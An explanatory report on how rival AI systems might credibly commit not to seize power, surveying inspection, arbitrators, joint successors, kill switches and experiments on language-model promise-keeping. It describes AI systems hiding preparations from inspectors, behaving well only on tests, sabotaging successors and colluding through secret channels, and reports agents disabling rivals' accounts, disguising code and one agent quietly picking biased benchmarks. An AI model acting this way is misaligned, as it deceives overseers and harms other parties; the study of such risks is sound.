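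Lin and colleagues propose that systems act through ordinary code, which language models can read. They tested this on games in which the players mainly needed to coordinate, so their results provide little evidence about whether a reader would notice a planned betrayal. They also mention that, by Rice's theorem, no general method can determine how every possible program will behave. This limit matters less if A wants B to trust it, because A can choose a program that is easy to check, and B only needs a method that works on that program.

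But a simple program could not run a system as capable as A. The system could use readable code for its dealings with B and a neural network for all its other decisions, including whether to build weapons. The code would then bind A only in its dealings with B, which B has less reason to fear than A's other decisions.

Two copies of the same network could recognise each other by comparing their weight files, even if neither could interpret the weights. If A and B were such copies with different instructions, they could tell that they shared a network but not how it would act. The same network may act differently in different situations, and only A is able to take everything. B's own plans might hint at what A would do, but B has never had A's opportunity.

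B could also run a copy of A in a simulated world where A has the chance to seize power. This test works only if A cannot tell that the world is simulated. Otherwise, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, a system could behave well on the test inputs and misbehave on all others. A real opportunity to seize power might involve years of events and a great deal of physical detail, which would be very hard to simulate convincingly.

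Inspection can also weaken the dependence between the two systems. B needs a copy of A to simulate it or examine its network, and might be able to use that copy to do A's work itself. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, suggest a solution to a similar problem with other kinds of secret information. An AI system could examine the information inside secure hardware, report its conclusion, and then delete everything else. If A and B could both trust the hardware, B could learn whether A was safe without learning how to replace it. However, researchers have extracted information from such hardware, for example by measuring memory access times.

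### Preparations outside the code

Even if B could read A perfectly, it might miss what A had done before the inspection. Leskelä warns that a system could secretly change its surroundings before making itself transparent. For example, A might hide a factory that will start making weapons in five years without further orders, then erase every trace of the plan from its own memory. B would find an honest system that intended to share, but the factory would still start making weapons.

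B would therefore have to inspect A's hardware, its property and the other systems it had built, as well as its software. Tennenholtz's model avoids this problem by assuming that players do exactly what their programs output. A real system might act through other machines, or persuade someone to act for it.

Leskelä sees a similar problem with systems made of separate parts. Smaller parts may be easier to understand individually, but a system could use a trustworthy-looking part for a hidden purpose. She also notes that two systems may have different strengths. If A knew more about chemistry than B, for example, B might read an entire plan for a weapon and mistake it for an industrial process.

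These problems are less serious as long as preparing a seizure takes resources that are hard to hide. A secret copy of A is of little use without computers to run it, and a hidden factory needs electricity and materials. B could compare A's purchases and power use with its declared activities. B would have a good chance of finding some of the machines if a seizure required thousands of them, but it might find nothing if the seizure required only a flaw in B's own software.

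### Changes after the inspection

Each program in the game acts as soon as it has read the other, but in the story A shares for years before it can seize everything. During that time, A could rewrite itself, be retrained or build a successor, so the software B approved might no longer be in control.

Schlegel and Sun mention that commitments based on code are weaker if the code can be modified later. Secure hardware can help by proving to outsiders which software it is running. But B would know only about the machines it was checking, and A could run a different version elsewhere. The proof also wouldn't show how the software would behave.

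A's software could instead apply the promise to every decision about its own future. It would refuse any change to itself that would let it break the agreement, and would build only successors that had made the same promise. Before pooling, B would have to check this rule as well as A's intention to share. The rule would also have to cover indirect ways of avoiding the promise, such as helping humans or another AI system build a successor that had not made it.

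A ban on all changes would be easier to check, but A would have to give up future improvements and might fall behind other systems. A and B could instead allow changes as long as B inspected each one first. This would work while B was still strong enough to respond to a refusal. Once A was dominant, it could skip an inspection without consequence, so B would have to be confident by then that A's software would never lead it to do so.

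Each improvement could also make A harder for B to understand. If B did not improve, it would eventually be inspecting a system far more capable than itself. B could improve at the same pace as A, or both systems could rely on a more capable third system to do the inspecting.

### Redesigning for transparency

Leskelä's most hopeful suggestion is that advanced AI systems could redesign themselves so that others could understand them. Systems smarter than human researchers might discover the basic principles of intelligence and replace their untidy networks with simpler designs. They would have a reason to do so if being trusted made trade more profitable. She therefore suggests that early systems might be very capable but bad at making commitments, while their successors are much better at it.

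Some interpretability researchers make the related argument that, for many tasks, a large number of different models perform about equally well, so at least one is probably easy to understand. Leskelä doubts that this extends to general intelligence, particularly when systems compete and have to use their computing power efficiently. She also points out that a simple design need not be transparent, because there could be many ways to build it.

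A redesign could make only some of a system's thinking readable. In the story, B needs to know only that A will not seize power or change itself into a system that would. If A could separate those decisions from the rest of its thinking, B could inspect them without examining how A proves theorems. But nobody has shown that a capable system can separate them. Almost any skill that helps A run factories or improve its computers could also help it take them over.

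A has the strongest reason to become transparent before B pools, since B can still refuse. If a redesign took longer than A needed to become dominant on its own, A would no longer need B's trust by the time it could earn it. In that case, B might prefer to pool early based on a partial inspection, or to make A delay its growth until the redesign was finished.

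## Arbitrators, joint successors and automatic devices

A and B may never be able to read each other well enough to rely on inspection. They could instead appoint an arbitrator, build a joint successor that replaces them both, or set up an automatic device that acts without a further decision from anyone. All of these take time, and A and B have to keep the peace in the meantime.

### Arbitrators that only check promises

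The mildest kind of arbitrator only checks whether promises are sincere. System A tells the arbitrator what it intends to do, and the arbitrator examines A and reports its conclusion to system B. The arbitrator needs no weapons and never holds the factories or data centres at stake. Leskelä thinks systems with unusual views about how society should work could accept such an arbitrator more easily than one that punishes, because they would only have to expect to benefit on average from being able to make voluntary commitments.

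The arbitrator has to understand A far better than B does. Leskelä supposes it would have vastly more computing power than the systems it examines, and probably no goals apart from its task. Even that might not be enough. She notes that no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, and that after years of work we still mostly don't understand a nematode worm's 302 neurons. She therefore expects an arbitrator to rely partly on indirect evidence, such as A's origins and history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

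A and B would then have to trust an arbitrator that neither fully understands. Leskelä answers that if several systems of similar ability build it together, each can be fairly confident that no other has secretly biased it. This is less reassuring if A and B build it alone, because A would only have to hide the bias from B, whereas a saboteur among ten builders would have to hide it from nine others.

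The arbitrator also has to add more value than it uses up. In the opening game, mutual trust raises the combined payoff of A and B from 2 to 6 a year. An arbitrator that used up 3 a year would leave each of them only 0.5 better off, and one that used up more than 4 would leave them worse off than with no arbitrator. The arbitrator would tend to need more resources over time, because it has to stay ahead of systems that keep improving. Leskelä suggests it could collect resources from the systems that benefit. They might need it only for a short, unstable period, after which they could have made most of the valuable commitments and settled into a fairly cooperative state.

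The arbitrator might also be dishonest. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) considers AI systems that rely on a mediator to vouch for one another's inner workings. The mediator can profit by taking a bribe to misreport them, since no single system can prove that the mediator cheated. In the opening game, A would pay up to 2 for a false report, the difference between its payoffs from seizing and sharing. If seizing were worth 201, A would pay up to 198.

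An arbitrator with no goals beyond arbitrating would have no use for a bribe. Leskelä also considers an existing system that others happen to find unusually credible, and that takes on the work to gain security and resources. Such an arbitrator might be quicker to set up, but it would be easier to corrupt.

An arbitrator that can confirm promises can also confirm threats. Leskelä hopes its builders would add minimal rules against aggression. Most of them should want such rules, since extortion destroys value on average.

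### Arbitrators that punish

An arbitrator that punishes only has to notice that A has broken a promise and be able to make A worse off for it. It does not need to know what A intends. But if it is strong enough to defeat A after A has taken over B's factories, it could probably have taken those factories itself. Leskelä sets this kind of arbitrator aside for the related reason that a world with such a central power no longer has several independent powers in any meaningful sense.

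The builders could try to give the arbitrator goals that rule out a seizure of power. They would then need the same assurance about the arbitrator that they lack about each other, and a mistake would be harder to correct.

They could also keep the arbitrator weak. Suppose A has a power of 5, B has 4 and the arbitrator has 2. The arbitrator cannot defeat either of them alone, but if A attacks B, the arbitrator can join B, and together they have 6 against A's 5. In the coalition model described earlier, the arbitrator would also refuse to help A remove B, because A could then remove the arbitrator. This arrangement fails once A's power exceeds 6. A stronger arbitrator would protect B for longer, but one with a power of 10 could defeat A and B together.

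### Networks of partial trust

AI systems might manage without a central arbitrator if some of them already trust each other. Suppose that A and B do not trust each other, but both trust C, which shares many software components with A and has a long history with B. Leskelä suggests that A and B could then verify their agreements through C. Systems could also sell such checks to one another, which might be cheaper than building one enormous arbitrator.

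C would expect payment. Leskelä points to the Myerson value, a formula from game theory that divides a joint gain according to what each party adds, counting only groups whose members can communicate. If a deal between A and B is worth 6 and depends on C vouching for them, each of the three gets 2. If a fourth system, D, could vouch for them equally well, C and D would get only 0.5 each, and A and B would get 2.5 each.

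Trust weakens as it passes along a chain. If each link is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a chain of five is right only about 77% of the time. That may be enough for ordinary trade, but deterring a seizure can require a 99% chance of detection (see the previous section). More referees would help only if they were independent. Sun and colleagues warn that software agents are especially prone to Sybil attacks, in which one party pretends to be many, so A could create ten apparent strangers to vouch for it.

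Leskelä calls the step from this sketch to a realistic scenario "shaky". Whether useful links exist depends mostly on how the systems came about, though human developers could deliberately create more such links.

### Merging into a joint successor

A and B could also merge into one party. In *trade or merge?*, a message to an AI mailing list, Dai (2008) compares two AI systems with two companies that can either trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each lacks information the other has. A merger avoids some of these problems but adds others, because the people running the merged company may pursue their own interests.

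AI systems might avoid both sets of drawbacks. Dai proposes that they build a third system that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The original systems could not break their promises afterward because they would no longer control anything. They would have to check the successor only while building it, which Dai thinks is much easier than proving what code an existing system is running. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also suggests that AI systems could jointly oversee the construction of a system they both trust.

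A and B first have to agree on how much weight each goal gets. Suppose they hold resources worth 100 in total and a war would destroy 20. A would have a 60% chance of winning and B a 40% chance, and the winner would keep the remaining 80. War is then worth 48 to A and 32 to B on average. Any division that gives A between 48 and 68 is better for both than war. If they split the gain from avoiding war equally, A gets 58 and B gets 42.

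Even when a merger is possible, each side still has an incentive to arm. If A could raise its chance of winning to 70% before the talks, the same rule would give it 66, so it would be willing to spend up to 8 on weapons. Talks could also fail because both sides were too confident. If A thought it had a 75% chance of winning and B thought it had a 55% chance, they would expect 60 and 44 from a war, and no division of 100 could satisfy both.

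A weight of 58% also does not guarantee A 58% of the resources. Suppose the successor has 100 units of resources, each of which can produce one theorem or one telescope, and it maximises 0.58 times the number of theorems plus 0.42 times the number of telescopes. It would produce 100 theorems and no telescopes. A and B could avoid this by writing the division of resources into the successor's goal. They could also have it choose one goal at random, with a 58% chance of theorems, which would give them the agreed amounts on average. If both goals had suitable diminishing returns, such as logarithmic ones, the weights would produce the 58–42 split directly.

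A finished successor would also solve the problem of shifting power. Once A has handed over its resources, it can no longer grow or demand better terms, so B's 42 is safe as long as the successor keeps its goal.

Some systems may be unable to merge. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later post on merging, gives the example of a corrigible system, which lets humans shut it down or change how it works. Such a system apparently could not merge with one that humans cannot correct, because the successor could not have both properties.

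Dai thinks any society of AI systems might merge voluntarily until only one is left. He also suggests that minds able to rewrite themselves but not merge could all adopt a common goal if a trusted third party checked the changes. But this process might stop once only two groups remained, because no third party would be left.

More modestly, A and B could build a joint delegate for a single deal. Economists have studied how companies gain from appointing a manager whose incentives differ from the owners'. For instance, a manager told only to keep the company in a market will respond to competitors differently from one told to maximise profit. Leskelä suggests training a delegate for one bargaining situation in view of the other side. But she doubts that bargaining can be separated from enforcement, and enforcement would probably still need a more capable system.

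### Sabotage and the handover

A merger is most vulnerable before the successor takes control. If the successor's goal were a short piece of readable code, A and B could both check it. If the successor were a neural network, they could agree on every training example and still end up with a system that neither wanted. A could also plant a flaw before the joint work began, for example in the chips or software tools it supplied.

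Suppose that A tries to make the successor serve only A. If B misses the sabotage, A gets 100. If B catches it, they go to war, and A gets 48 on average. An honest successor gives A 58, so B needs about an 81% chance of catching the sabotage to deter it. B gets 42 from an honest successor, nothing from a corrupted one and 32 from war, so it should go ahead with the successor only if it thinks the chance of corruption is below about 24%.

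The handover also creates a risk that one side will keep its resources and attack the successor. Suppose A holds 60 of the resources and B holds 40, and each side's chance of winning a war equals its share. If B hands over its 40 first, A could keep its own 60 and fight the successor. A would have a 60% chance of winning and getting the 80 left after the war. If it lost, the successor would still spend 58% of that 80 on theorems, A's goal. On average A would get about 67, more than the 58 it would get by keeping the agreement. The successor should therefore drop A's goal if A fails to hand over its share, which would cut A's average from fighting to 48.

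Both systems are safer if they hand over their resources gradually and in proportion. By the halfway point, A would hold 30, B would hold 20 and the successor would hold 50. If A then attacked the other two, it would have a 30% chance of winning and would expect only 24. The danger therefore shrinks as the handover proceeds, as long as A has no hidden reserves and no single asset decides the outcome of a war.

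Faster detection does not always make such a process easier. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a model of rivals deciding whether to stop racing to develop AI. If one has to stop first, faster news helps, because a rational rival learns of the stop sooner and stops too. But if both are supposed to stop together, faster news also makes it more attractive to wait and check that the other has stopped. A and B could be similarly tempted to wait at every step of a simultaneous handover.

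### What agents do with a perfect device

An ideal automatic device would carry out any plan that all parties accepted. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, studied whether self-interested learning agents would use one. In their "Markov commitment games", each agent first proposes an action for itself. The agents then see all the proposals and decide whether to commit to the combined plan. If all commit, the game itself carries out the plan. If any agent refuses, each chooses its action freely.

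They tried this in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector received 0 and the other player −3. The agents' combined payoff, averaged over ten training runs, was −2, the best possible. Without a joint commitment, their probability of cooperating fell to zero, so the cooperation came from the device rather than a change in their preferences. Agents that trained independently without the device settled on mutual defection, as did agents using a method for learning contracts that transfer rewards.

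In another game, one player could gain 2 only if the other lost 1, so no single round offered a deal that helped both. Agents that could commit to several rounds at once learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 per round instead of 0.

Zhu and colleagues also tested larger groups in a game where agents could contribute to a common pool that grew by half. The second column below shows how often all the agents accepted the joint plan. The fourth column is a calculation that assumes the agents shared the pool equally.

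| Agents | Agreement rate | Combined payoff | Payoff if all contributed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 0.997 | 1.0 | 4 hours |
| 3 | 99.4% | 1.491 | 1.5 | 7 hours |
| 5 | 99.6% | 1.989 | 2.5 | 12 hours |
| 10 | 99.1% | 3.659 | 5.0 | 32 hours |

The larger groups agreed almost as often as the small ones, but apparently on worse plans. Groups of ten agents achieved about 73% of the possible gain, which suggests that they often accepted plans in which some members contributed little or nothing.

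In all these games, the environment enforces promises by assumption. The experiments are therefore evidence that simple agents can learn to use a reliable device, but they don't help A and B build one that A could not break later.

### Cryptographic commitments and smart contracts

Real devices can enforce much less. A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. A runs its decision through a mathematical function and publishes the result. B cannot work out the decision from the result, but when A later reveals the decision, B can check that A has not changed it. This can prevent some kinds of cheating. For example, in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a dishonest auctioneer who sees every bid can add a fake one just below the highest, and sealing the bids makes that harder. But a commitment only proves what A decided earlier, and A can still act differently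 when the time comes to share.

A smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain, can also move property. A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together so that no single one can easily alter it. A could place a deposit under the program's control, and the program would pay it to B if A broke the agreement. Sun and colleagues report that smart contracts already coordinate software agents with millions to billions of dollars at stake.

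Sun and colleagues use this experience to show what can go wrong. The operators who put transactions in order can see a pending trade and insert their own trades just before or after it to take some of the profit. An agent might also flood the network to keep other agents' commitments from arriving. A more basic problem is that the program has no direct way to check whether A has locked B out of a factory, so it depends on reports. If A can falsify them, A will get its deposit back even after betraying B.

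Cryptography can also prove that a program ran correctly. When Sun and colleagues wrote in 2023, this was possible for neural networks the size of GPT-2, a small early language model, but it made them take 10 to 20 times as long to run. Most deployed systems instead relied on catching and penalising cheats. That approach works poorly when rare events bring very large gains, and Sun and colleagues cite one such incident, which caused a $20 million loss. Seizing power would bring A a far larger gain, and although the contract could pay B the deposit, it could not take the factories back from A.

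### Physical triggers

Physical devices can act on factories and weapons directly. Leskelä's example is the control systems that the Soviet Union presumably built during the Cold War to launch a nuclear counterattack based on sensor readings alone. She notes that the Soviet government told outsiders little about these systems, which made them less useful as a deterrent. She also warns that automatic devices work poorly in unexpected situations. Unusual weather, for example, has contributed to nuclear weapons nearly being launched by mistake.

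A trigger can also destroy the promiser's own assets. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Kokotajlo's plan for an agreement between the United States and China. If the agreement broke down, each side could use kill switches in the other's data centres to destroy the computing hardware that the other had built since signing. The two countries could also build new data centres on neutral ground, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that destroying them would be less likely to start a world war. The plan relies on large data centres being easy to find, and Kokotajlo estimates that they hold about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI. A and B could use similar devices only if A could not secretly disconnect the switches.

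### Tying the hands of a powerful party

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a similar problem between states. It considers how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they would not attack while they still could. The United States is in A's position, and its rivals are in B's. The paper classifies the costs a state could take on according to when the state incurs them.

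| Kind of cost | When the promiser pays | Does it make breaking the promise less attractive? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | Yes |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers some or all by keeping the promise | Yes |

Destroying resources to show good faith does not bind A, because A loses them whether it shares or seizes. If A destroyed resources worth 1, it would get 2 by sharing and 4 by seizing, so it would still seize. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state would willingly accept such a loss, because avoiding an early attack preserves its chance to dominate later. In their model, a penalty for breaking the promise restrains an aggressive state only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination. An aggressive state usually has as much reason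 as a peaceful one to accept the penalty at the start, so accepting it is little evidence of a state's intentions.

One way to impose such a penalty is escrow, a form of hostage posting in which an independent party holds the assets. If that party returns the assets on a fixed date, the promiser can wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could instead keep AI chips permanently in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips after a betrayal. But if powerful AI made a country much richer, an amount that seems huge today might be trivial to it. It might also be able to take the chips back by force, though to do so before the host destroyed them, it would have to attack its rival and the host at the same time, which is harder than attacking the rival alone.

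Other proposals would remove the ability to attack. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only in response to aggression. Rivals would have to check that such weapons made up enough of the arsenal, that nobody could remove the restriction, and that the owner was not secretly building ordinary weapons. The owner might fake an attack on itself to unlock the shield, while a rival might hide a real attack to keep it locked. A simpler rule, such as disabling a weapon when it enters certain territory, is harder to cheat because the weapon only has to detect its own location.

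Patell and Guest also discuss "automatic degradation", in which a device locks or destroys its owner's important assets if the owner strikes first. In their simplest example, a switch cuts the power to military data centres. They see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. A participant could report a serious violation to the United Nations Security Council, and sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A rival might try to trigger the device by faking evidence of an attack, so the owner would want strong safeguards before accepting a severe penalty.

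Restrictions on hardware could stop an AI system from gaining dangerous abilities. One proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would build enforceable limits into the chips that run AI. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take "several years" to develop. A system without obvious military abilities might still do research that leads to new weapons, or help to build a successor without the restrictions. Rivals would also have to rule out secret data centres using chips without these limits.

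Patell and Guest find that credible restraint is very hard to achieve if rivals are certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power and will want to use it. They are more hopeful when rivals doubt either of these, because modest reassurance could then be enough to prevent an attack. Restraint might also be needed only until the rivals catch up. B could benefit in the same way if it doubted that A could ever seize everything, or expected to rebuild its defences within a few years.

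### Lasting until the mechanism is ready

Joint successors and central arbitrators need the most cooperation before they start to work. A and B would have to share designs, watch each other's work and contribute large resources, all while A might be growing stronger. In the merger example, B gets 42 if they finish before A can seize everything, nothing if they don't, and 32 on average by fighting now. B should therefore join only if the chance of finishing in time is at least 76%. If each year of construction carries a 10% chance that A becomes dominant, B should accept a two-year project, which has an 81% chance of success, but not a three-year project, which has a 73% chance.

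A might also have reason to delay the successor. If it expected to be dominant within two years, it could do better by waiting than by finishing the successor and accepting 58. Limits on growth could prevent this, as long as B could detect a breach in time. Active shields and hardware restrictions also need a long period of peace, because the parties have to develop the technology and then replace or inspect their existing equipment. Missing even a few pieces of equipment could leave enough for an attack.

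Other mechanisms have fewer prerequisites. Trust networks can start from existing links. A can move some of its chips to another system's territory without B's help, although B still has to find out what A has kept at home. Smart contracts already exist and could secure small deals immediately. Humans could start developing an arbitrator before AI systems can threaten one another, and Leskelä thinks leading AI laboratories could already coordinate such projects.

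A and B could use these simpler devices as protection while they build stronger ones. At each stage, as in an exchange by instalments, A would have to lose more by leaving than it could gain. Deposits alone would probably not ensure this, so B would have to keep control of something A could not do without, such as the power stations, until the successor was ready to take them over.

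## Whether current AI systems keep their promises

Most of the mechanisms described so far do not exist yet. Today, whether an AI agent keeps a promise to another agent depends mainly on its incentives, its instructions and the habits it acquired in training. Researchers have tested this mostly in games with small payoffs. The details of each experiment matter, because the same model can break nearly half its promises in one experiment and almost none in another.

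### Promises the models did not choose

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on six standard games, mainly with three to five players. In each trial, the researchers told one model which action it had publicly announced and what the other players had announced. The model then chose its real action in private. It was told to maximise its payoff, there was no penalty for breaking a promise, and the game ended after one round. The researchers put each situation to each model five times and counted its most common answer.

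On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of situations. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so most often, at 68.2%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B least often, at 29.4%. The rate was 63.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 56.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The number of players made little difference.

Many of these broken promises harmed nobody. In one game, each player in a joint project gets three times the lowest effort anyone makes, minus twice its own effort. Suppose a model has promised an effort of 5 and another player has announced an effort of 1. The model would get −7 by keeping its promise, but it could get 1 by lowering its effort to 1, without reducing the others' payoffs. Shi and colleagues therefore sorted broken promises by their effects, assuming that the other players did what they had announced.

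| Effect of breaking the promise | How often models did this when they could |
|---|---|
| The model gains and the group is no worse off | 72.9% |
| The model gains and the group loses | 38.4% |
| The model does not gain but the group does | 27.7% |
| Neither gains | 19.3% |

The second row is the most relevant to A and B, because A's seizure would benefit A at B's expense. Models differed widely around that row's average. In another game, each player has five tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. Holding tokens back always helps the player and hurts the group. With three players, GPT-5 and three other models broke 83% of their promises, or about five in six. That is the rate to expect from a model that keeps only its promises to contribute nothing. Qwen3-30B kept all of its promises.

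Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most models, most of this reasoning showed little or no sign that the model had noticed it was breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly maximising their payoffs without reflection rather than deliberately deceiving, though they acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may leave things out.

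A simpler explanation for some of this is that each model only read that it had announced something and had not made the promise itself. Shi and colleagues argue that models that break promises assigned to them would probably break their own too, but evidence from a similar game suggests that this can be wrong.

### Promises the models made themselves

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) let agents announce their own plans. Five agents played a 20-round game in which each received 20 new tokens per round and chose how many to put in a shared pool. They were told to maximise their own earnings. The pool grew by 60% before the agents shared it equally, so an agent got back only 0.32 tokens for each one it put in. If all five contributed everything, each would end the round with 32 tokens instead of the 20 it started with, but each could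 earn more by keeping some back.

The researchers first ran the game without any messages, using the same model for all five agents.

| Model | How often it contributed anything | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 9.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 8.44 |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 1.52 |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0 |

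Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution as cooperation, so Claude could score 100% while keeping half its tokens.

In the experiments that allowed messages, the agents kept most of their promises. The researchers counted a promise as broken if an agent's contribution differed from the promised amount by more than 5 tokens or 25%. Qwen Plus made 143 promises of a specific amount and broke 13.3% of them, about ten times the rate of any other model.

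Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Shi and colleagues' pool game, it broke between 42% and 49% of the promises assigned to it, depending on the number of players. In Seyedin and colleagues' study, it chose its own promises and broke at most 2% of them under each of three rules about who could see punishments. Possible reasons for the lower rate are that these agents could choose promises they meant to keep, met again in later rounds, could be punished, and were all copies of the same model. The two studies don't show which of these mattered most, but a rate from a single round with assigned promises clearly can't be used to describe a model's behaviour in general.

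### Talk and punishment

In some of Seyedin and colleagues' experiments, one of the five agents was a manager. It could see what each agent had contributed and spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishment. Each token it spent took 3 from the target. An agent that held back all 20 tokens gained 13.6, so the manager could cancel that gain by spending 5.

Grok contributed in 16% of cases in the first experiment and in 100% with a manager. Qwen's rate rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%, depending on how the group chose its manager, but it still broke 13% to 33% of its promises. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the increase in cooperation to enforcement, but the groups with managers could also exchange messages, which the groups in the first experiment could not do. With messages but no manager, Grok contributed in 95% of cases and Qwen in 62%, so talking may explain most of the change.

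Cooperation also depended on who could read the messages. Across the six models, it averaged 59% without messages, 92% when agents could speak publicly, and 70% when they could only send private messages. Gemini cooperated less with private messages than with none. Seyedin and colleagues suggest that public messages create norms that the agents follow, while private ones lead to side deals that nobody can enforce.

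The private deals were particularly unreliable. The agents elected a manager every five rounds, and candidates could offer rewards in exchange for votes. Of the deals that the researchers could trace from the vote to the reward, the parties fulfilled only 18%. The voter broke 39% and the manager broke 33%. Like A after B has pooled its resources, a manager that has just won already has what it wanted when the time comes to give the reward. The voters could threaten to elect someone else, but the threat was weak. In groups made up of one model, no manager lost any of 27 elections.

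Hiding punishments made some models break slightly more promises. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke no promises when everyone could see whom the manager had punished and why. When the manager punished anonymously, they broke 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of their promises, respectively. DeepSeek broke none in either case, and Qwen broke about 21% in both.

Small differences like these may be due to chance, because Seyedin and colleagues ran each setup only five times and report no measure of how much the results varied. Gemini contributed 96% of the time in one run and 55.5% in another, in what appear to be two runs of the same experiment, with no messages and no manager.

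### Betrayal when others can no longer retaliate

In the pool game, nothing the other agents did could stop a manager from punishing them. The board game Diplomacy is closer to the case of A and B, because a successful betrayal can leave the victims too weak to respond. Seven players compete for a majority of the important places on a map of Europe. They need each other's help to advance, but the rules don't make them keep their agreements.

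Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, built agents for the board game Diplomacy that were specialised game-playing programs, not language models. Two agents could agree to leave each other alone for the next turn, or agree on the exact moves both would make. They then added agents that accepted these contracts but broke them whenever that looked better. Against opponents that always kept their contracts and never reacted to a breach, the more calculating contract-breakers won two to three times as often.

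The researchers tried two defences. Some agents refused any further contracts with an agent that had broken one. Others kept playing to win but gave equal weight to lowering the offender's chances of winning. The second defence worked better. When most of the players punished offenders this way, agents that freely broke contracts won less often than the punishers.

An agent that waited longer before breaking a contract did better. Kramár and colleagues designed it to keep all its contracts until it had enough to gain by breaking one and the other players had become too weak to retaliate effectively. They then searched for the thresholds at which the agent won most often against six punishers, running more than 40,000 games for each setting.

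In the version of the game with peace agreements, the agent kept 99.8% of its contracts under the best settings. When it broke one, it did so at turn 82 on average, in games that lasted an average of 101 turns. It won 53.1% of those games, but it had waited for a favourable position and might have won many of them anyway. Across all games, it won only 1.7% more often than the punishers. Punishment therefore worked well on average, but it did not prevent betrayal in the few positions where it threatened the agent least.

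An agent that has kept 99.8% of its agreements may therefore still betray its partners when they cannot respond. This fits Leskelä's warning about honesty at low stakes, though the experiment does not show that agents come up with such a plan themselves. Kramár and colleagues programmed the agent to wait before betraying its partners, and used the search only to find how long a wait benefited it most.

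The punishers' behaviour was not fully stable either. Punishing an offender used up effort that could have gone into winning, so an agent could gain by leaving the punishment to others. Kramár and colleagues suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a reputation system, might help sustain cooperation.

### Secret pacts between language models

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) studies alliances in Liar's Bar, an elimination game in which four players take turns placing cards face down and saying what they are. The next player may challenge the claim, and whoever is wrong faces a growing risk of elimination. The researchers offered agents either a secret channel for messaging one partner or secret hints on how to play as a pair. In the standard offer, the researchers told agents that the tool was unfair to the other players,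 and agents could refuse it.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools, the channel and the hints, at least 98% of the time. In games between four small models, the allies coordinated against the other players and scored higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every offer, but this depended on the wording. When a neutral description left out the unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Several newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the openly unfair offer and accepted the neutral one.

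Agents that join a pact against others may still betray each other later. In the coalition model described earlier, betrayal matters most after two systems have removed a third, when the stronger of the two can turn on its partner. Zeng and Rudzicz mainly compared allies with outsiders, so their results provide little evidence about that stage. Players eliminated from one game of Liar's Bar also returned in the next, and each series ran for 50 games, so an ally that turned on its partner would have had to face it again.

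### Fights over one software project

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a conflict in which one agent could lock the others out. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to one server and told each to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. None of them knew about the others at first, and only one could finish the task as instructed. Anthropic ran this 120 times with each of several Claude models, for four hours each time.

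All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their code as another agent's. Some runs ended when one agent took away the others' access, and others ended when all but one agent gave up. Anthropic counted a run as a truce only when all three agents agreed on how to end the conflict.

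The outcome of the conflict varied greatly between models. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or without any settlement. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models that Anthropic tested mostly settled within two hours.

In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained to each other that they had conflicting instructions, and asked a human to decide. In several runs with Mythos 5, they instead agreed to a contest to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Rust agent won, and the two losers abandoned their own instructions and gave up the project.

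The losers in those contests kept their agreement when it went against them. Anthropic gives no figures on how often agents later broke a truce, and no truce could last more than a few hours before the run ended.

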